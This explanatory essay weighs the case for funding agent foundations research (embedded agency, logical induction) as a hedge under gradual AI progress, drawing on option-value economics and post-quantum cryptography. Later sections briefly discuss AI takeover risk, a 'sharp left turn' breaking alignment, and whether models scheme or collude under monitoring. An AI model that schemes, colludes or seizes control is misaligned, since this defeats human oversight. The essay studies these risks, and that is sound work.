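# The case for funding agent foundations as a hedge when AI progress is gradual

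## What is agent foundations, and why does gradual progress put its funding in question?

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research into how agents reason, make decisions and pursue goals, and how they should. An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a future AI system that runs a company. The purpose of the research is to align advanced AI, which means making it reliably pursue what its makers intend. Most of the field's results are definitions and theorems.

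The name "agent foundations" comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) was the institute's first research agenda. Its core and largest part was highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the search for agents that will pursue the objectives people give them even in situations the programmers never imagined. The agenda also covered tolerance of human error and the specification of good goals. HRAD consisted of four problems.

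### Four problems about agents

Standard theories of rational action put the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the problem with this in *Embedded Agency* by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, can hold every possible version of the game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she cannot hold an accurate model of all of it in her head. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can change herself, for better or worse. Her own choice is also part of the world she is modelling.

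There is a good theory of Alexei, but no comparable theory of Emmy. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its observations, halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in the program that describes it, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computer could run it, and none of the computable environments it considers could contain it.

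The second problem is decision theory. An agent could choose by working out what would happen after each available action and taking the best, but a deterministic program will take exactly one action. If it knows itself well enough to predict which, it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong with an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent searches for proofs about the consequences of its actions. It takes the $5 if it can prove that doing so yields more than taking the $10, and otherwise it takes the $10. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0", it would take the $5. That would make the first half of the statement true, and the second half would also be true, because in logic a false premise implies anything. So a proof of the statement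 would make the statement true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, holds that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

An agent that designs a more capable agent, or rewrites itself, has to decide whether to trust the result. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem Vingean reflection, after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict minds smarter than one's own. The agent cannot check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to argue in general terms. The obvious argument is that the successor reasons as the agent does and the agent's reasoning is sound, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. For an agent that relies on formal proof, this argument leads to a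 contradiction, for reasons that go back to Gödel's theorem that a sufficiently strong consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. Researchers have found partial ways around the obstacle in toy models.

The remaining problem, logical uncertainty, produced the field's best-known piece of mathematics.

### What is a fair price for a digit of pi?

Someone who has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi should presumably assign a 10% probability to its being a 7, since there are ten digits and no known reason to favour any of them.

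Ordinary probability theory does not permit that answer, because if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, this follows from mathematics alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. Otherwise, the probability that it is a 7 must be zero. These rules suit a reasoner who already knows every consequence of her beliefs, which no real reasoner does.

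*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed treating probabilities as prices. In this scheme, every mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one, which settles the bets.

Suppose the reasoner posts a price of 50 cents for "the nth digit of pi is a 7", for later and later digits. A trader can sell one share per digit. Over a hundred digits he collects $50 and pays out about $10, $1 for each of the roughly ten digits that turn out to be 7s. If he lets old bets settle before he opens many new ones, he never has much at stake, and his winnings grow without limit. If the price were 5 cents, he would buy instead, paying $5 per hundred digits and collecting about $10. He has nothing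 to gain from buying or selling only when the price is near 10 cents, unless he knows some fast method of predicting digits.

The logical induction criterion generalises this to all claims and all traders with limited computing power. A reasoner meets it if no efficiently computable trader can make unbounded profit with bounded losses by trading at the reasoner's prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. Because some bets may never settle, Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings in every way consistent with what the slow process has proved by that day. The trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

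Their main theorem is that a computable procedure can meet this standard. The proof uses the fact that if a trader's orders change smoothly as prices change, there are always prices at which that trader makes no trades. The procedure therefore combines the traders into one big trader, adds more of them each day, and posts prices at which the big trader makes no trades. Many good properties follow from this one standard, including the 10% for late digits of pi, provided that the digits are hard to predict.

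But these guarantees concern the long run, so such a reasoner could still post an unreasonable price for the 87,653rd digit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and does not make decisions. Their work precisely states part of what it means to reason well about mathematics before proofs are available.

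### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

MIRI's original reason for working on agent foundations was that powerful AI may have to be right the first time, so its builders must understand it beforehand.

Soares and Fallenstein began with the weakness of testing. They cite an experiment, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Its design passed the test in a way no one had thought of, by using the tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. A system smarter than its programmers could find much stranger shortcuts, and its failures could be catastrophic, so Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal account of why a system should behave well outside the laboratory.

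Such an account states exactly what problem the system should solve and explains why this particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, so they proposed to start with the statement. Their precedent was chess, where Claude Shannon in 1950 described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No machine could search the whole tree, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut.

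Demski and Garrabrant add a small mathematical argument about testing. Suppose a program should print only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. To trust the program completely, an observer must see at least as many 1s as the longest run that a bad program of that length can print before its first 0. That number grows with the length of the program faster than any computable function. Engineers rarely face this worst case, which concerns arbitrary, unreadable programs, but it shows that even a very long clean test record is not proof that a program is safe.

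The rest of the argument depended on a deadline. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped set up the agent foundations team, says he thinks ordinary science could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He argues that there will be no retries, because failure on "the first really dangerous try is fatal". MIRI's *Why AI Safety?* adds that progress will probably speed up as AI nears human ability, which leaves little time for a late change in research direction.

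### Building an agent, or becoming less confused

The research could help in two quite different ways, and its supporters have not always kept them apart.

One aim of agent foundations is to develop theorems precise enough that engineers can eventually design an advanced AI from them and know how it reasons. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, an older research page, favours this kind of approach, using precisely specified decision algorithms instead of methods such as genetic algorithms, so that people can understand why a system behaves as it does.

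The other aim is what MIRI calls deconfusion, which means replacing muddled concepts with ones clear enough to reason with, whether or not a usable algorithm comes out. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares uses the example of a ten-year-old who asks what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused about infinity than the child, but an ordinary student today can reason about it because later mathematicians worked out the right concepts and passed them on. Soares thinks "optimization" and "aiming" an AI at a task are now roughly as poorly understood as infinity was then, and he denies that solving the agent foundations problems would directly tell anyone how to build an aligned system. Yet the same update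 announced a search for new foundations for optimization as an alternative to today's machine learning, which seems close to working out how to build one.

Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, reviewed the published and informal arguments for HRAD and found that proponents had sometimes made more than one case for it, or left it unclear which they were making. They also identified a more ambitious case than using the theory to build an AI, in which the theory would let people predict roughly what *any* advanced AI will do, including one that somebody else trained by methods nobody understands.

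The difference should matter to a funder because building from theory helps only if researchers complete a design and developers adopt it over whatever they already have. Deconfusion can bring partial benefits earlier, but it is much harder to say what those benefits are.

### What gradual progress changes

The main challenge to the 2014 reasoning was a different picture of how AI would arrive. Much of it came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had himself co-written agent foundations papers. The picture involves three ideas.

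In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes very powerful through many intermediate systems, and people study and use each one before the next appears. Prosaic AI is advanced AI built by extending known machine-learning methods. In Christiano's words, building it "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". Iterative alignment means making AI safe by repeatedly building systems, observing their failures and fixing them.

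Gradual takeoff and prosaic AI together undermine the argument for doing theory first. If takeoff is gradual, developers get a long series of attempts, and many of the early failures happen in systems too weak to do lasting damage. If AI is prosaic, lessons from one system mostly carry over to the next, because the same methods produced both. Iterative alignment can then work, and a funder can instead support research that gets visible results on existing systems.

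Both conditions are needed, because a slow sequence of unrelated designs would teach developers little about the next one, and a familiar method could still produce a sudden jump in ability. Even when both hold, some system must be the first that could do irreversible harm, so developers still face Yudkowsky's first critical try, but with far more relevant experience than he expected.

*What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, harshly criticizes the strategy that grew up around Christiano's ideas, but judges that events have vindicated him on both points, since takeoff has been much slower than Yudkowsky first predicted and AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamentally new insight into what intelligence is. The researcher is still enthusiastic about agent foundations, as a way to align neural networks that developers would have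 built anyway, and thinks Christiano and MIRI both made the mistake of treating an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an AI from scratch. If that is right, prosaic AI weakens the case for the first of MIRI's aims but not the second.

### Who does the work now

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy change had become its top priority. Two months later, MIRI (2024) reported that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with separate funding, but decided against both.

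MIRI's stated reason was that AI was advancing so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. They still did not believe that experiments would be enough. The field therefore faces two separate objections. Christiano's picture suggests the theory may be unnecessary, and the field's former sponsors think it will come too late.

Some researchers still work on agent foundations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth (University of Waterloo) and Hutter (Google DeepMind and the Australian National University) tried to turn common criticisms of AIXI as a model of an agent inside its world into theorems. Alex Altair writes in *Agent foundations* (2025) that he spends his days reading mathematics books and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He runs no experiments, because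 he thinks existing AI models do not yet show the phenomenon he wants to understand. A critic replied in the comments that humans and current models are both at least somewhat agentic, and that a theory that can't describe either gives little reason to trust it when dangerous systems arrive.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that starting early meant the work might turn out to be irrelevant, but that making no preparations at all was the larger risk. Gradual progress makes irrelevance more likely and a lack of theory less dangerous, which leaves a more modest case for funding agent foundations. The work is cheap compared with the rest of AI research, and if progress doesn't go as expected, because capability jumps, trial and error stops working or a new kind of system appears, people may need the theory badly and have no time left to develop it.

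## What do option value, hedging and portfolios mean when the asset is research?

People who call agent foundations "cheap insurance" may be making any of three claims. The first is that a small research programme provides information about whether a larger one would be worth funding. The second is that the theory would be useful when other ways of aligning AI fail. The third is that a field should not rely entirely on one assumption, whatever the alternatives are. Abernathy and Rosenbloom drew almost the same distinctions in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (1969), a study of managers who pursue several approaches to a problem at once. They found that this can give managers better information, keep their options open or protect them if one approach turns out badly.

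Any of these claims can be true while the others are false, and they have different implications for what a funder should do after years without results.

### Paying a little to find out

Suppose a full-scale programme of theory costs 20 and brings benefits worth 100 if the theory turns out to be useful, and nothing if it doesn't. The units don't matter. If the chance that the theory is useful is 10%, committing to the programme now is worth

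0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

and a sensible funder declines. Now suppose that a pilot costing 2 would reveal whether the theory is useful. The funder pays the 2 in every case, but she pays the 20 only in the one case in ten where she already knows that she will get 100 back:

−2 + 0.1 × (100 − 20) = +6

The theory is the same, but the pilot is worth paying for because the funder can stop after it, as she will nine times out of ten. With these costs, immediate commitment makes sense only if the chance of usefulness is above 20%, while the pilot breaks even at 2.5%. A funder can therefore think a large theory programme is a bad idea and still have good reason to pay for a small one. At a 1% chance of usefulness, though, even the pilot loses 1.2 on average.

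Weitzman, Newey and Rabin made this argument about liquid fuel from coal in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* (1981). Officials in the United States were debating a crash programme to build a large industry, although estimates of the fuel's cost ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel. Weitzman and his colleagues thought the government should instead ask whether the prospects justified paying to learn more. In their main calculation, a $10 billion development programme that the government could stop at any point was worth starting even if coal fuel was expected to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. The government would build the industry only if the costs turned out to be low, so it could ignore most of the bad outcomes that worsened the average.

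Oil companies face a smaller version of this choice. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, point out that a cheap seismic test can be worth buying even when the company expects the well to lose money. The company should tolerate worse average prospects when the test can remove more uncertainty.

The calculation for agent foundations depends on three assumptions. The pilot must be informative, but researchers may prove encouraging theorems about a theory that nobody ever uses, or give up on one that would have worked. There must be enough time after the pilot's result to scale up before the AI systems that need the theory arrive. And the funder must be able to find researchers who understand the subject, because spending 20 on people who don't will not buy the full programme. The pilot helps a little here by training some of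 the researchers needed.

### When it is better to wait

The economists who developed the idea of option value mostly used it as a reason to wait before acting. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a motorway around Paris that would destroy public forests. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, published the same year, Arrow and Fisher examined the general problem of developing land when the development cannot be undone.

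*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restated the argument in a two-period model. In an example with invented figures, a government could build a dam that would bring 10 in the first period. In the second, it would bring either 60 or −40, depending on how valuable the valley's wildlife turns out to be. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 10. Building now is worth 20, and building later based on the same average is worth only 10, so the government seems to have no reason to wait.

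But suppose biologists will find out about the wildlife before the second period. If the government waits, it can choose to build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 60 = 30, so it is better than building immediately. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk.

But waiting isn't always right, as Fisher and Hanemann emphasise in their reply to a critic. If the dam brought 25 in the first period, building at once would be worth 35 and would still be the best choice.

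Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), applied similar reasoning to firms that cannot recover the cost of a factory once they have built it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that their option value was the same as the environmental one, but the two appear to differ in the dam example. Arrow and Fisher's measure is 20, which is how much learning adds to the value of waiting (30 instead of 10). Dixit and Pindyck's is 10, which is how much the government gains by not having to decide everything now (30 instead of 20). A research funder should care about the second number, because it compares flexibility with the best she could do without it. Fisher was still right that the option to wait has value only if the decision maker learns something by waiting.

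Option value can be a reason to start a research programme if doing the research is the only way to get the information. Fisher and Hanemann argue that information that comes only from acting favours a small start, whereas information that arrives whatever the decision maker does favours delay. For example, nobody can be sure that there is oil under the sea off California without drilling some exploratory wells. Even when drilling is the only way to find out, the right size of the start depends on how much drilling that takes.

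A funder of agent foundations needs both kinds of information. She will learn whether the field's problems are solvable only if somebody works on them, which is a reason to pay for a pilot. But whether AI keeps advancing gradually and whether trial and error keeps working will become clearer even if nobody funds any theory, so she might as well wait for evidence on those questions.

There are also irreversible losses whether or not the field is funded. Nobody can recover a salary once it is spent, and a research group may be hard to reassemble once its members have taken other jobs. Defenders of the field can therefore adapt the argument for preserving the valley and say that a small group should be kept together because restarting from nothing would be slow. This argument is stronger if more of the knowledge is in people's heads than in their papers. Closing an institution's programme also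 doesn't always disperse its researchers. MIRI's team, for example, planned to continue independently.

### Running several approaches at once

A funder who decides to start now must still choose whether to fund theory alongside experimental work or wait until experiments have failed. Nelson (1959) studied this problem for the US Air Force in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*. He concluded that parallel projects are most clearly worthwhile when the advance sought is large, there is real doubt about which approach is best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

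In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through an example Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The test has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of revealing a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the expected total is $90 million and 58 months. With two built at the same time, it is $88 million and about 51 months, so the second prototype more than pays for itself. A third raises the expected cost to about $91 million but saves another four months, which is worthwhile if each month of delay costs $1 million.

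Scherer objects that Nelson left out a cheaper plan, in which the Air Force builds one prototype and builds another only if the first is poor. With up to three attempts, this plan has an expected cost of $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but it takes almost 66 months, so running approaches in parallel mainly saves time.

If developers could count on discovering that their experimental methods had failed, and then had decades to work on something else, it would be cheaper to try experiments first and fund agent foundations only if they failed. The case for funding both at once therefore requires a deadline. Scherer also found that there is more reason to run projects one after another when one project's results improve the next one's chances, and theorists may well learn from experiments which phenomena need explaining. Even so, the cheapest schedule usually includes some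 work from the start. In one of his calculations, each project had a 5% chance of success and the sponsor wanted a 95% chance that at least one would succeed. The best plan over six periods was to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17 projects, stopping as soon as one worked.

The search for fissionable material for a bomb in the Second World War shows why people may want to keep an approach that looks inferior. American officials initially supported five methods, which they expected in May 1942 to cost about $100 million each. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation was one of the two favourites in December 1941, and officials cancelled its production plant less than a year later. But all five methods had the same purpose, and officials could measure how much material each one produced.

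Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asked how a scientific community should divide its effort when everybody agrees that one method is better. In his fable, chemists want to know the structure of a molecule. X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so every chemist uses X-rays, and they still have not found it.

The chemists' individually sensible choices leave the community with a poor division of labor, because an extra person adds less to a method that already has plenty of people. In Kitcher's simplest model, a method with *n* workers succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited workers and *k* measures how quickly adding workers brings the method close to that chance. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that at most one of the methods can work.

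Suppose there are 100 researchers, and the two methods have a *p* of 60% and 10%. If *k* is 0.05, about 14 people can realise half of a method's potential. The community should then put 68 people on the better method and 32 on the worse one, which raises its overall chance of success from about 60% to 66%. If *k* is 0.01, realising half takes about 69 people, and all 100 should work on the better method. So some chance that a neglected approach will work isn't enough to justify spreading out, because it also matters how much a few people can achieve.

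Kitcher's other model is less encouraging for small programmes. In it, progress is slow until a method has a critical mass of researchers, and a method with a tenth of the researchers it can use achieves less than 3% of its potential. If agent foundations is like that, a token programme would be cheap but would produce very little knowledge.

The fable also assumes that people know each method's prospects and can recognise a correct answer. The philosopher Michael Weisberg's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes an alternative to Kitcher's approach. In it, scientists don't know at the start which approaches are fruitful and find out by exploring. Anyone choosing between theories of agency is in a position closer to theirs, which makes any precise division of the workforce hard to defend.

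### A hedge has to pay in the right cases

A hedge is a bet that succeeds mainly when one's other bets fail. Suppose experimental methods have an 80% chance of aligning AI, and theory has a 10% chance of producing a way to align it without them. If theory works only in cases where experiments would have worked anyway, it adds nothing. If its success is independent of theirs, it raises the overall chance from 80% to 82%. If it works only in cases where they fail, it raises the chance to 90%. A funder who knows only that theory has a 10% chance of success can't tell how much it would raise the overall chance.

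The defenders' best point is that theory doesn't depend on watching weak systems fail, so the problems that make experiments fail might not affect it. But some problems would affect both. If AI arrived too quickly for developers to test and repair their systems, theorists would also have less time to finish their work.

The comparison with insurance also makes the research sound safer than it is. An insurer owes the money from the first day of the policy, but an unfinished theory may be useless in a disaster. A homeowner therefore has reason to keep her fire insurance even though her house hasn't burned down, but the same reasoning doesn't show that a funder should keep paying for theory while AI progress stays gradual. If the funder was buying information, a long run of failures is a reason to stop, because she has learned what she paid to find out. If she was buying a hedge, she should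 continue only if she still expects the work to produce something usable, and the absence of a disaster so far is no evidence that it will.

The portfolio argument is broader and weaker. It implies that a field which depends entirely on iterative alignment should also support something that doesn't. That need not be agent foundations, which has to compete with every other approach that rests on different assumptions, including policies to slow AI down. The argument applies to the field as a whole rather than to each funder, so a small funder can reasonably give all her money to theory if others already fund experiments, or none if they already fund enough theory. It is harder to decide how much of the field's total funding should go to theory.

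### What goes into the 10%

The 10% in the pilot example combines several separate judgements. The value of a theory programme is roughly

P(needed) × P(applies) × P(ready in time) × benefit − cost

The theory is needed if the other methods would not be enough. It applies if it describes the AI systems people actually build, or helps them build different ones. It is ready in time if researchers finish it and developers learn to use it before it is needed. The benefit is how much better things go with the theory than without it, and the cost includes the other work the researchers could have done.

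Each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. A sudden jump in AI ability would make the theory more necessary and leave less time to complete it, so multiplying the chance of needing the theory by the chance of finishing it in an average future would overstate its value.

A 10% chance could come from a 40% chance that the theory is needed, a 50% chance that it applies and a 50% chance that it is ready, none of which looks extreme. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of two on each of these numbers. If all three are half as large, the product falls to 1.25%, and the pilot goes from a gain of 6 to a loss of 1.

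The pilot also can't settle every factor. Suppose it shows whether the theory would apply and be ready, but not whether anyone will need it. It then has a 25% chance of success, after which the full programme is worth 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20. The pilot's value is −2 + 0.25 × 20 = +3, half of what it was before. If the chance of need were only 20%, even a successful pilot would not justify scaling up, and the 2 spent on it would be wasted.

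### A theoretical hedge that paid

Post-quantum cryptography is an example of abstract research that people began long before they needed it. Much of the internet's security has relied on mathematical problems that are easy to set but hard to solve, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly solve factoring and a related family of problems. No such computer existed, but cryptographers still developed schemes based on other problems, many of them about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

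The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for proposals for post-quantum cryptography in 2016 and published its first three standards for it in August 2024. NIST also built a small portfolio by choosing a scheme based on error-correcting codes in 2025 as a backup for its main, lattice-based method of agreeing on secret keys, in case somebody finds a weakness in lattices.

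The hedge then proved useful against a threat its makers had not planned for. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and were unrelated to quantum computers. NIST's new standards use different mathematics and are unaffected. The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders can't yet judge how much damage the weaknesses would have done without a replacement.

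This supports the defenders of agent foundations in one respect, because it shows that research based on different assumptions can protect people against dangers nobody had in mind when it began. It also shows that such protection can take decades. The first standards came thirty years after Shor's algorithm, and Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, though they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

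Post-quantum cryptography had other advantages that agent foundations mostly lacks. For one, its products fit into existing systems. A browser and a server can switch from one method of agreeing on a secret key to another, although the change takes a lot of work. Nobody can install a theory of decision-making in a trained neural network, and logical induction is far too slow to use. Better concepts could change what developers test for or refuse to build, but someone would still have to turn those concepts into a method.

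Cryptographers also measure progress in a demanding way. Anthropic and OpenAI write that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. NIST was still evaluating HAWK, and no working system depended on it, so the attack removed a weak candidate with little harm. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could be no better time for AI to become good at such attacks, because the schemes that survive will deserve more confidence.

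Agent foundations also tests its ideas by attack, on a small scale. The agent that proves its way into taking $5 instead of $10 is a successful attack on a definition of rational choice, and the logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the reasoner. But surviving such attacks is worth less here. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's commentary, explains that anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A formal proof is harder to rely on because its value depends on whether it proves the right statement. That often takes a human expert to judge, and finding the right statement is most of the work in agent foundations.

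Cryptographers had largely defined security before they needed post-quantum schemes. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and others gave precise definitions for secure encryption and signatures, and later researchers could look for new schemes that met them. Agent foundations is closer to the stage of working out such definitions. Its present lack of usable products is therefore less damning, but a funder is also paying for longer and less certain research than the work that led from Shor's algorithm to NIST's standards.

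Finally, cryptographers could say in advance that a quantum computer able to run Shor's algorithm on keys of realistic size would make the new schemes necessary. A different danger arrived first, but experts could recognise it because a mathematical weakness can be demonstrated. The equivalent for agent foundations would be the point at which trial and error stops keeping AI safe. That point may be hard to recognise, because developers might fix the visible symptoms of a problem and disagree about whether the cause remains. A failure too obvious to dispute might come too late to start a research programme. A funder who plans to scale up when the theory is needed should decide beforehand what evidence would convince her that it is.

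## In which futures would the theory be needed?

Funders who support agent foundations as a hedge usually have particular futures in mind. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, described his in *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a note on a $25,000 grant. PIBBSS is a smaller programme that brings people from other sciences into AI safety, and Kidd saw it mainly as a place for basic research that was unlikely to succeed. He thought MATS's mixture of about half basic and half applied research was the better overall strategy. But existing institutions were neglecting basic research, and the large funders were moving away from agent foundations. He thought such research might be critical if he was wrong about the future.

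He could be wrong in several ways. Developers might fail to build an AI just good enough to take over alignment research. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, might be more likely than he expects, and so might a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities spread quickly into new areas and the methods that kept it aligned stop working. AI might also take longer than he expects, which would give slow research time to mature.

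A commenter replied to Kidd that the theory makes no difference whether takeoff is slow or fast. In a slow takeoff, alignment is much easier, and the methods developers already use will probably be good enough. Those methods fail if takeoff is fast, but developers will have pressed ahead with them anyway and nobody will have time to replace them. The commenter allowed two exceptions but thought both unlikely. Somebody might find evidence of a coming fast takeoff strong enough to make developers stop, or theorists might find a method so good that developers would prefer it even when progress is slow.

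The dilemma is a good test of each future that defenders of the theory worry about, because a future is a reason for funding only if people in it need the theory and still have time to use it.

### A jump after years of steady progress

Progress can be gradual for years and then become abrupt. In *What just happened?* (August 2026), Richard Ngo judged that Christiano was right about takeoff. That is fair about the years so far, but Christiano's 2018 forecast covered the whole of takeoff. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy has been growing at about 3%. Neither doubling has happened yet, so the forecast could still fail if growth later rises abruptly enough.

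Christiano now thinks AI progress could be very steep. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Christiano also puts the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These estimates are compatible with his gradualism. Ngo credits him with arguing that AI's improvement of AI would ramp up continuously, and a continuous curve can become very steep.

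The best evidence about the curve of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

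The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster.

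Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. AI progress comes from growth in computing power and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power keeps growing as before, total progress can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. Tripling that rate with the same computing power for experiments therefore takes 3² = 9 times as much labour.

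Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and she stresses that the figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which gives her estimate some support.

Whether AI progress turns into an explosion depends on a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research, which produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks AI supplies research labour much faster than he had believed, but he is less sure that labour alone can keep progress accelerating. A twofold speed-up is hard to reconcile with the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any acceleration, but a shortage could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. He considers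 the evidence strong that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate that an explosion will follow. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two or three times as fast.

Other forecasters disagree about the same evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless somebody deliberately slows down, 2027 will bring automated AI researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, gave it more than 50%.

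None of this is yet a discontinuity in the strict sense. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see steady progress with one jump, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models show progress speeding up. A series of steps inside the company may therefore look like a jump to the public.

Iterative alignment depends more on how long people have to study each step than on the number of steps. Suppose developers take six months to find and fix a model's main faults. If AI progress doubles in speed, their newest models will by then be ahead of the repaired one by what used to be a year's progress. If it speeds up tenfold, they will be ahead by what used to be five years' progress, and the repairs may concern a kind of behaviour that no longer matters.

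Theory would then have to justify confidence in a system that nobody has had time to test, by showing which of its properties last as it becomes more capable. Vingean reflection, the problem of trusting a successor that one can't predict, is a formal version of this. It would also be a practical problem in an intelligence explosion, since each generation of AI would help design the next. Developers would need the answer before the explosion began, when they could still build it into their systems. The commenter is therefore right that a fast takeoff leaves no time to start on the theory. It may leave time to use a theory that people developed during the gradual years, but on the shorter forecasts very few of those years are left.

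### Repairs that hide the fault

Iterative alignment can also fail when progress is gradual, because developers may miss a failure or wrongly believe they have fixed it.

The visible record on alignment is fairly good so far. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gave his impression that more capable models were also better aligned on several measures, including how well they followed the written specification of their intended behaviour. He thought alignment had kept improving even though developers had arguably passed the point where people could reliably supervise the models' work. He also saw little sign of models scheming or colluding, which meant developers could use some models to monitor others.

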